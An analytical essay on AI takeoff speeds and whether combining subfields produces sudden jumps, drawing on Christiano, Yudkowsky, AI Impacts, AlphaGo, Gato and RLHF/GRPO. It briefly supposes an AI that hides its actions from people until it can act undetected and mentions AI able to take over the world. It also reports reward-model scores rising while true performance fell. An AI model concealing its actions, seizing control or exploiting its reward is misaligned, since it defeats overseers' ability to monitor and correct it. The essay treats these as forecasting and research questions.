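People can also do the steps that AI systems cannot yet do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, considered discontinuous progress extremely unlikely. The most plausible route he could think of was that narrow AI systems might accumulate until together they could do almost everything, and the integrated whole might be much stronger than half of them. He doubted even this, because people could usually do the missing part of the work themselves. In the five-ability example, a person who performs the weak step with a score of 0.6 raises the total to 0.39 before any AI can do that step.

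AI Impacts discusses a related argument that a machine can replace a person at a task only once it reaches some minimum on every skill involved, and by then it will be far better than a person at several of them. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that a new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. But people can't use some of a machine's advantages in this way. A computer that reacts very fast but can't drive safely is of little help to a driver with slow reactions, so speed is a better candidate for a jump than knowledge, which a person can look up and use.

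The premise that each subfield supplies a distinct ability is also weaker than it looks, because after midtraining a model already has some of the ability that RL is supposed to supply. Still, the subfields depend on each other in at least one way, since RL needs pretraining, or something like it, to produce the first successes.

Joining the parts can also take more than one step. Some attempts to mix RL with pretraining were unstable. Okawa and colleagues found that fine-tuning a finished network was generally not enough to teach it a capability it had failed to learn, and that combinations of rarely seen features took considerably more training than familiar kinds of pictures. Both findings come from a toy system, but they suggest that a developer who adds a part late may have to retrain the others, which takes time and produces intermediate versions.

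Gleave argued more broadly that AI had advanced through the accumulation of many tricks and a great deal of computing power, rather than through sudden insight. He allowed that one technique sometimes makes a whole new class of problems solvable. He also thought that the computing power used for AI could increase suddenly if funding dried up for some years while hardware kept improving, and then returned. But when he spoke, well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on computing power.

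### Why weak versions tend to come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for smooth progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano revived some of the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments and added new ones.

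Christiano's main claim is that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI. Developers want useful systems, so if some property makes AI much more useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the first version is slow or expensive. Christiano agreed with a reader's summary that designers are always trading off generality, speed and cost, and that the range of choices open to them widens gradually.

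He also argued that each system would have a slightly worse predecessor that somebody had a financial reason to build. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, because even six months of the resulting profits would repay the cost.

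Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, would be fast by ordinary standards. World output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, whereas today's world economy takes far longer than four years to double. He later put the chance of a sharper takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, at about 30%.

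Research habits also make sudden jumps less likely. A researcher who tries a combination and gains a few points on a benchmark can publish it at once, and a company can sell it. The experiments that moved RL into pretraining are typical, since researchers published them before anyone knew whether the idea would matter at full scale. If one of these combinations becomes powerful, its weaker versions will already be public.

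AI Impacts adds an economic argument, in reply to the idea that smooth technical progress could cross a payoff threshold, as when a boat that improves a little each year suddenly becomes much more useful because it can reach the next island. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets flew faster than 500 metres per second, and that existing guns managed 100. Manufacturers would spend more and more to reach 500 sooner than ordinary progress would allow, until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it appeared, bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the higher cost would offset most of the benefit.

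AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well history supports it. The argument also depends on foresight. The gun makers know that their target is 500 metres per second and how far they are from reaching it. If nobody knows that two subfields would work far better together, nobody will spend heavily on combining them early, and the whole benefit can arrive at once. Large sums now go into AI research, which makes an overlooked combination less likely, but investors fund the ideas they already believe in.

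Under the multiplying rule, researchers could overlook a combination that would produce a jump. Suppose two of the five abilities are at 0.1 and the other three are at 0.9, so performance is 0.007. Raising either weak ability to 0.9 brings performance to only 0.066, which may be hard to tell from failure on a short or noisy test. Raising both brings it to 0.59. Researchers who add one part at a time, and keep only what produces a visible gain, may drop both ideas. This is the best reply to the claim that weak versions always come first. But it requires that neither part be useful on its own, and most of the methods discussed so far, from search to tool use, were adopted because they improved something.

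AI Impacts also lists an argument it calls "starting high", which is that a new kind of machine may have no useful weak version. Half a word processor, for example, is not a worse word processor. The first aeroplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was already about 40 feet wide, and people had not worked up to that width from insect-sized planes. Perhaps artificial general intelligence, as an unusually new kind of thing, would also start at a high level on some measure that matters. AI Impacts answers that things which start high tend to be unimportant, because people have usually pursued any important goal by other means beforehand. It also points out that humans are a working example of a lesser general intelligence, and that they did not immediately become vastly more intelligent.

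AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but it called the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which introduced the collection of arguments, Grace (2018) wrote that she did not yet find any of them very compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter gave substantial probability to a sudden, local takeoff, and she asked readers to send her their favourite arguments.

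### The missing gear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects the inference that a slightly weaker predecessor would have only a slightly smaller effect. In 2008 he suggested that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when the last gear is added. His fullest defence of that view, and the fullest by anyone, is his almost line-by-line response to *Takeoff Speeds* in a 2021 exchange with Christiano.

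Yudkowsky accepts that every system has predecessors. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but none of them flew 80% as well as the Flyer. But he denies that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights has 95% of the ability, or that one with 95% of the technology has even a tenth of the effect. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, came out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

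He separates two steps, from technology to cognitive ability and from cognitive ability to effects on the world. Even if technology improves smoothly, a jump could occur at either step. A small design change might unlock a large gain in ability, or ability might grow steadily until the system can do something that changes its situation. He argues that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to keep still, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act, so a small improvement in ability would produce an enormous change in behaviour.

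One of Yudkowsky's illustrations fits the four premises closely. He suggested that chimpanzees already have perception that they can partly steer by imagination, a store of concepts, memory of past events and memory for skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. In the five-ability example, this would mean that four scores were already high and evolution raised the fifth. Yudkowsky then imagined a company doing something similar with software and immediately running the result on a hundred times as many processors. He offered this as a scenario that nobody had ruled out, and warned readers not to treat his whole position as depending on it.

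Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are good at, such as building reactors, so chimpanzees are of little use for them. Human developers do aim at useful general ability, so they should develop weaker forms of it first. AI Impacts agrees, and adds that someone who had selected for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that the difference lies mainly in individual brains, since much of humanity's success may come from sharing discoveries through language.

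Yudkowsky replied that, whatever caused the leap, it shows that a small addition to some designs can bring a wide range of abilities. Evolution made small changes to a brain suited to chimpanzee life, and the resulting brain could later do nuclear physics, though it had never been selected for that. He argued that developers could reach such a design before weaker AI had much effect on the economy, especially since regulation and slow institutions delay the adoption of weaker systems. He expected world output to stay on its trend until very shortly before the end.

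This reply refutes any claim that smooth progress is certain, because one real case shows that a leap is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a leap is. Human evolution is only one case, and it is unclear from the record how much of the gap came from a single addition and how much from the accumulation of culture afterwards. Yudkowsky's other main analogy, the nuclear pile, is about feedback, where neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. It is more relevant to AI systems that improve AI research than to combining subfields.

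Yudkowsky's example closest to ordinary machine learning is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which surprised specialists in 2020. He attributed its success to many ideas that had precedents scattered around the field and that only DeepMind knew how to combine. If he is right, the parts matured separately and outsiders saw no weaker version of the full combination. But the first AlphaFold had surprised the same specialists two years earlier, and someone arguing for smooth progress could call it the weaker version. Yudkowsky treats the two as separate shocks, with only the second good enough to begin replacing other methods. On a graph of prediction accuracy, both would be large steps in a short series, and how surprising the second looks depends on whether the first is counted as part of the trend.

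### A new design instead of a new combination

Someone might also discover a single method that does what the separate subfields do now. AI Impacts discusses this as the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find the key idea in one step and gain most of the value from it. Supporters point out that human intelligence evolved quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go may cover a large class of other intellectual work. Some suspect that deep learning is already the algorithm. If so, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, and progress is more likely to be smooth. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and evidence that very simple inventions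 tend to cause jumps.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, has since developed this idea in more detail. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in practically every field. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, will get there. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he points to the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure. The instructions for building it have to fit into a fairly small genome, yet humans learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

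His estimates differ greatly from most forecasts. He guesses that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that starts from language models, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. He thinks the transition could take between zero and two years of calendar time, with zero meaning that the new design became both clearly relevant and superintelligent within a single training run. He also thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a system to human level. He presents all of these as guesses, and thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

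Byrnes explains the missing weak version by contrasting the new design with language models. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, and he expects the same imitation to limit them eventually. A system that had to work things out for itself would lack that head start. Its early versions would look poor beside language models that were already good at nearly everything people wanted, so hardly anyone would use or fund them, and they would not show up in the measures that people watch. By the time the new design could outdo a language model at anything important, most of the obstacles between it and superintelligence would already be gone.

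Byrnes also responds to the claim that developers would already have made any easy improvement. AI Impacts had argued this about hardware, saying that nobody would leave adding more of it until last if doing so produced outsized gains. Byrnes agrees that this can be true of any one ingredient, but argues that it can't be true of all of them, since something must be limiting progress. For progress to be smooth, that limit would have to let the new design achieve impressive results yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of anything that would do both. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of small improvements in language models comes largely from their heavy use of data and computing power, so a brain-like system would have no such series.

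He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in technologies with a large profit to be made. The exceptions he lists include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat that spread in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction, the one example he qualifies, had already drawn much serious research.

The argument is weakest where it infers a short development time from a simple core. The core of a modern language model is also simple enough for a competent programmer to learn from a short guide, yet thousands of researchers took years to turn the 2017 transformer into the systems of 2026. Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't need most of that work. That is true of a finished brain, but it doesn't show how many designs would fail before researchers got from current knowledge to a working copy. He also relies heavily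 on the premise that language models won't reach superintelligence first. He doesn't argue for this premise, and he expected events to settle it quite soon.

When a new design might arrive is a separate question from how suddenly it would improve. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted T years a T / (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within about five. The post also mentions the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, who expects the first artificial general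 intelligence to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

If Marcus is right about combining methods, the jump in Byrnes's scenario would be less sudden. Developers have been able to combine nearly every kind of learning they have tried so far with imitation of human text. If a brain-like method could be combined with it too, developers would add the method to language models as soon as it improved any result they cared about, probably while it was still weak. Its later progress would then show up in systems that people were already using and measuring. The gap that Byrnes describes would open only if the new method could not be combined with the old ones until it was nearly finished.

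## Earlier combinations: game-playing programs and single networks for many tasks

DeepMind built two systems that combined separate parts of machine learning, and published tests of both with parts removed. AlphaGo (2016) used supervised learning, reinforcement learning and search to play one game, Go. Gato (2022) was a single network trained on 604 tasks. AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier Go programs, while Gato mostly did things that specialist systems already did, often less well.

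### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Go therefore has about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. A program can reduce this number by considering fewer moves at each turn, or by evaluating a position without playing on to the end. Considering only ten moves per turn leaves 10¹⁵⁰ sequences. Considering every move but looking only 20 moves ahead leaves about 10⁴⁸. Doing both leaves 10²⁰, few enough for a program to sample usefully.

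Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they built AlphaGo to do both. They first used supervised learning to train a 13-layer network, the policy network, to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. They also trained a much cruder predictor, which was right 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

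In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day and about 1.3 million games, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

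The third step was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. To avoid this, they had the reinforcement-learned network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

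Search brings the parts together during play. AlphaGo simulates many continuations of the game, and at each position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves a strong human might play and shifts toward those that turn out well. When it reaches a new position, the value network estimates the position's value, v, and the crude predictor quickly plays the game to its end, a procedure called a rollout, to get a result, z. AlphaGo averages v and z and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most often.

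Fitting the parts together took some experiment, because joining the strongest version of each would have produced a weaker program. The original policy network worked better inside the search than the reinforcement-learned one, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the reinforcement-learned network's games.

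### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues held a tournament between the full program and versions with parts missing, with five seconds per move. The last column shows how often each version beat Crazy Stone, the highest-rated older program, which had an Elo rating of 1929.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating | Wins against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 | 100% |
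| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 | 74% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 | 80% |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 | 36% |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 | 8% |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 | 5% |

The versions without the policy network still searched, using a simpler source of move probabilities.

Whether the parts add or multiply depends on the scale. Adding the value network to rollouts alone raises the rating by 620 Elo points, and adding the policy network instead raises it by 959. If these gains added up exactly, the full program would be rated 3036, which is 146 points above its actual rating, so the gains nearly add on the Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 620 points multiplies the odds by about 35, and a gain of 959 by about 250. Together the networks multiplied the odds by about 3,800, so their effects on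 the odds roughly multiply, though they fall short of the full product of about 8,900.

The result is different for rollouts and the policy network. Adding rollouts to the value network alone raises its rating by 422 points and adding the policy network raises it by 522, but adding both raises it by 1,235. Even on the Elo scale, the two together added more than the sum of their separate gains. However, the ratings are too rough to support fine distinctions. The policy network without search was rated 560 points below the version that combined the value network with rollouts, so it should have won about 4% of their games, but it won 48%.

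Each of the three versions with one part missing had a higher rating than any older program in the tournament, so the system did not depend on its last part to work well. DeepMind could have released these versions one after another, and the public would have seen a series of smaller steps. The last column also shows how the choice of opponent can exaggerate a gain. Adding the policy network to rollouts raised the win rate against Crazy Stone from 5% to 98%, because it took the program from well below Crazy Stone's level to well above it.

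### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

Go programs had been improving for decades. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017. The early ratings are unreliable because the programs seldom played in human tournaments. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) attributes some of the later progress to a search method introduced in 2006, which could use many processors at once, and to deep neural networks, which programmers began to try in late 2014.

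The AlphaGo tournament gives a rough measure of the trend because it included GnuGo, a program built on pre-2006 methods, which was rated 431. If that was about the standard of 2006, the best programs before AlphaGo gained some 1,500 points in nine years, or 166 a year. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, or 5.8 years of progress at that rate. The version that ran on many machines was rated 3140, which put it 7.3 years ahead of Crazy Stone. After subtracting up to a year for the time since the previous best program, the jump comes to about five or six years.

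The estimated size of the jump depends on which trend is used. Zen, another leading program, had reached an amateur rank of 5 dan by 2011, and the best programs in the tournament were at 6 dan. One rank is worth roughly 230 points, so programs improved by only about 58 points a year over those four years, and AlphaGo would be a jump of 16 to 20 years at that rate. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the longer trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which would make AlphaGo slightly late. None of these estimates is near the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump, but the middle of the range is at least as big as the 2008 jump in computer chess.

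The day before AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage published the essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He argued that people should adjust for computing power, data and effort before calling AlphaGo's progress sudden. Its largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two people on its Go program. Brundage noted that with a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest experimental version of Zen.

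DeepMind's tests of different hardware support part of this argument.

| AlphaGo's GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 | 252 over Crazy Stone |
| 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| 8 | 2890 | 152 |
| 176, on many machines | 3140 | 250 |
| 280, on many machines | 3168 | 28 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was about one amateur rank ahead of Crazy Stone. With two, it was 809 points ahead, two-thirds of the lead it had with 176, so most of the advance didn't depend on a huge cluster. The table also can't cleanly separate the effect of computing power from that of method, because Crazy Stone used no GPUs, while AlphaGo needed them to run large neural networks during play. Method and hardware were also complementary, since the networks made more computing power useful and that power made the networks fast enough to use. Brundage himself thought that the same algorithms would probably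 not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier.

Weaker versions of AlphaGo's combination of search and machine learning already existed. The strongest older programs narrowed their search with predictors trained on expert moves, and other researchers had added simple value functions to the search. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developer added neural networks. One premise of the argument for a jump, that nobody is using a weaker version, was therefore false for Go, yet AlphaGo was probably still several years ahead. A weaker predecessor prevents an enormous jump, but a well-funded team can make several years' worth of improvements before it publishes anything.

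Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo supports the case for sudden progress. In a passage quoted on Issa Rice's wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend, so playing strength did not rise smoothly from its technical forerunners to AlphaGo. The wiki also raises the question of whether strength jumped within DeepMind. The versions of AlphaGo with parts missing are only indirect evidence on this, because the researchers made them from a finished system whose value network had already benefited from all the earlier training. They do show that programs of intermediate strength were possible.

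### What the successors removed

DeepMind's next programs were simpler and stronger. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started from random moves. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer needed rollouts. Search now also served as a teacher during training. For each position, the search produced improved move probabilities π, the finished game supplied the winner z, and the network learned to predict both by minimising

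(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the network's forecast of the winner and p(a) its probability for move a. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better targets.

In October 2017 this program won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, that May. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The supervised learning that had started the process in 2016 turned out to be unnecessary, because self-play could get reinforcement learning going by itself, given enough games. Those games required a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, or about tenfold a year.

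AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero was slightly better at Go than AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the board's symmetry. It also searched far more selectively than conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program.

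In chess, AlphaZero's gain over Stockfish was small compared with the trend. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a research centre on technology policy, estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3400, AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500, and the historical rate of progress at about 50 points a year. The gap is therefore worth about two years of progress, minus the time since Stockfish reached its level. The same post cited an estimate that perfect play would have a rating of only about 3600, so no method could have raised the rating by much. Go had much more room for improvement, which is one reason a similar combination gained so much more there.

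MuZero (2019) also worked without being given the rules. It learned a model of how each move affects the game and searched within that model. According to DeepMind, it matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Each successive program needed less from its designers, who no longer had to supply human games, hand-made board features or, finally, the rules. The learned model made the method more widely applicable but not much stronger at the board games.

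AI Impacts has considered the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. It asks whether anyone had cared enough about this measure to work on it, but has not investigated. One jump among many areas of AI research would barely change its expectations. If recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had been trying to improve, AI Impacts would consider further jumps more likely, partly because the popular expectation of them would seem better founded. AlphaGo may come close to meeting that condition because researchers had worked on Go for almost fifty years, although a jump of five or six years may not count as substantial.

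### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

AlphaZero used one method for three games, but each game had its own separately trained network. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a model called Gato to use a single set of parameters for all its tasks. They converted all their data into one stream of tokens. Text became fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, images became square patches, and button presses became whole numbers. Continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, were sorted into 1,024 bins, each with its own token. Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token, as a language model does. Its loss included only predictions of text and actions, not images or sensor readings.

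Gato learned by imitating recordings of specialist agents that had already mastered each game or simulated robot. Most of these specialists had been trained by reinforcement learning, which Gato itself did not use. The researchers found it best to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's top performance. The recordings made up about 85% of the training data, and text and images made up the rest. To show Gato which task it faced, the researchers began each test with part of a successful demonstration.

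Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of the specialist it had learned from. Its average score was 93% in a set of simple worlds with written instructions and 91% in three-dimensional mazes, but only 31% on the main set of 51 Atari games. When it controlled a real robot arm to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes, it did about as well as a system trained only for stacking. Gato succeeded 24.5% of the time on one group of shapes, compared with 23% for the stacking system, and 50.5% on another group, compared with 39.3%.

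The clearest test of whether learning many tasks hurt Gato's performance was in Atari. The researchers trained a second network of the same design and size on Atari games alone. It did better than the average human in 44 of the 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. In the other seven, the specialists that supplied the data had also been below human level. At this size, learning the other tasks clearly made Gato worse at Atari, though Reed and colleagues think a larger version might close the gap. They kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

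### How much one task helped another

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from training, then fine-tuned several networks on a few demonstrations of each task. The networks differed only in their earlier training. These tests used a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters.

| New task | After similar tasks only | After all of Gato's data | After text and images only |
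|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Helped | Helped most | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Helped | Helped slightly more | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum score | No further benefit | Helped |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Most of the benefit came from training on similar tasks. Text and images helped only in the 3D world, where the scenes look fairly natural, so training on photographs may have helped. In boxing, a network with no previous training seemed to do better than any of the others. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

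Gato appeared to show much stronger transfer on one new robot task, but its training on captions and video games probably contributed little. The task was to put a blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, under three hours of work, and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task managed 0.5%. Gato's earlier training data already included thousands of examples of the same robot arm putting red blocks on blue ones. In a related simulated test, a network trained only on block stacking did best overall, ahead of one trained on all of Gato's data.

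*RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor to Gato that focused on robot arms. One network learned to perform 141 variations of its training tasks on several kinds of simulated and real robots. On the block-stacking benchmark it did about as well on average as Gato and the stacking specialist, so its wider range of tasks neither hurt nor clearly helped. A smaller version, with 364 million parameters, at least matched single-task networks at building pyramids but was worse at building towers. This again suggests that a small network has to divide its capacity among its tasks.

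Transfer may be stronger in larger models. The larger of Gato's three versions performed better after the same amount of data and generally needed fewer demonstrations to learn a new task. All three were tiny by the standards of 2026. Gato's context window was also only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few moments of a game, which left little room to learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

### Parts that improve the same decision

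All of AlphaGo's components contributed to every move. The policy network determined which positions the value network evaluated, and those evaluations determined which moves the search explored further, so improving either network led to better decisions throughout the game. The different kinds of data Gato trained on were not connected in this way. Training on picture captions could improve its play in the Atari game Boxing only by teaching the network something that Boxing also requires, and apparently it didn't.

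Removing parts is therefore a good way to test whether the parts of a combination help each other. If performance on the same task falls, the parts were complementary. If it stays the same or rises, as it did when the researchers trained a network on Atari alone, the combination has only put separate abilities in one place. Such a combination can still be useful, since one model may be cheaper to maintain than hundreds and may learn a related task faster.

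Merging models can also look like a jump if progress is measured by how many tasks one model can do. Reed and colleagues mention a 2017 network that learned eight speech, image and text tasks together. Five years later Gato learned 604 tasks, which would be a very steep rise on a graph of tasks per network. But specialist systems could already do the games and simulated robot tasks, usually better than Gato, which had learned from recordings of them. Scores on a benchmark that rewards a single model for covering many tasks can therefore jump when a developer merges existing abilities, even though the best performance on each task has not changed.

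## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) both change how a language model chooses the next token. Pretraining teaches the model to produce plausible text, and RL makes the outputs that earn a reward more likely. Developers first based the reward on human preferences and later on automatic checks of the final answer. The automatic checks led to reasoning models, whose mathematics scores rose steeply in late 2024. The history of these models is therefore a good test of whether combining subfields produces sudden jumps.

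### Learning from human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, so it did not reliably answer requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to show what a good answer looks like. The company fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts, including answers the contractors wrote. The contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

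The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training lowered the loss

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The function σ converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

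In the RL stage, the model received a customer's prompt, wrote an answer and got one score for the whole answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, then adjusted the model to increase

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises answers that the earlier model would have found unlikely. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a model that optimises it too hard will find answers that it overrates. RL also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers largely repaired this by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL stage.

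Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, the best that two of the researchers found after searching for an hour each. If preferences add up in log odds, as Elo ratings do, the prompt alone closed about half the gap. Supervised fine-tuning and then RL each improved the ratings further, so the full gain came in several steps.

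These ratings measure how useful people found the answers, not the model's ability to solve hard problems. Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as summarising code, but needed more careful prompting. The method also had weaker predecessors, which used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs in 2017 and text-summarising models from 2019.

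A learned reward also limits how long RL can usefully continue. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run in which the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek-AI therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage. For mathematics and programming, it relied on fixed rules that check the answer, which are harder to exploit.

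### The group method, step by step

GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each of a model's attempts at a problem with its other attempts at the same problem. If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
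| Reward minus the mean (0.25) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Divided by the standard deviation (0.433) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The last row shows the advantages. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the others, in proportion to these numbers. The rarer result in a group always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

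In a simplified case, a model chooses between a right method and a wrong one, and two adjustable numbers determine the chance of each. If the chance of choosing the right method starts at 25%, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises it to 34%. If later groups contain right and wrong answers in proportion to their current chances, the next four updates raise it to 45%, 58%, 69% and 78%. Improvement is fastest near 50%, but no single update produces a sudden jump.

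The full objective for a group of G answers is

(1/G) Σ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D,

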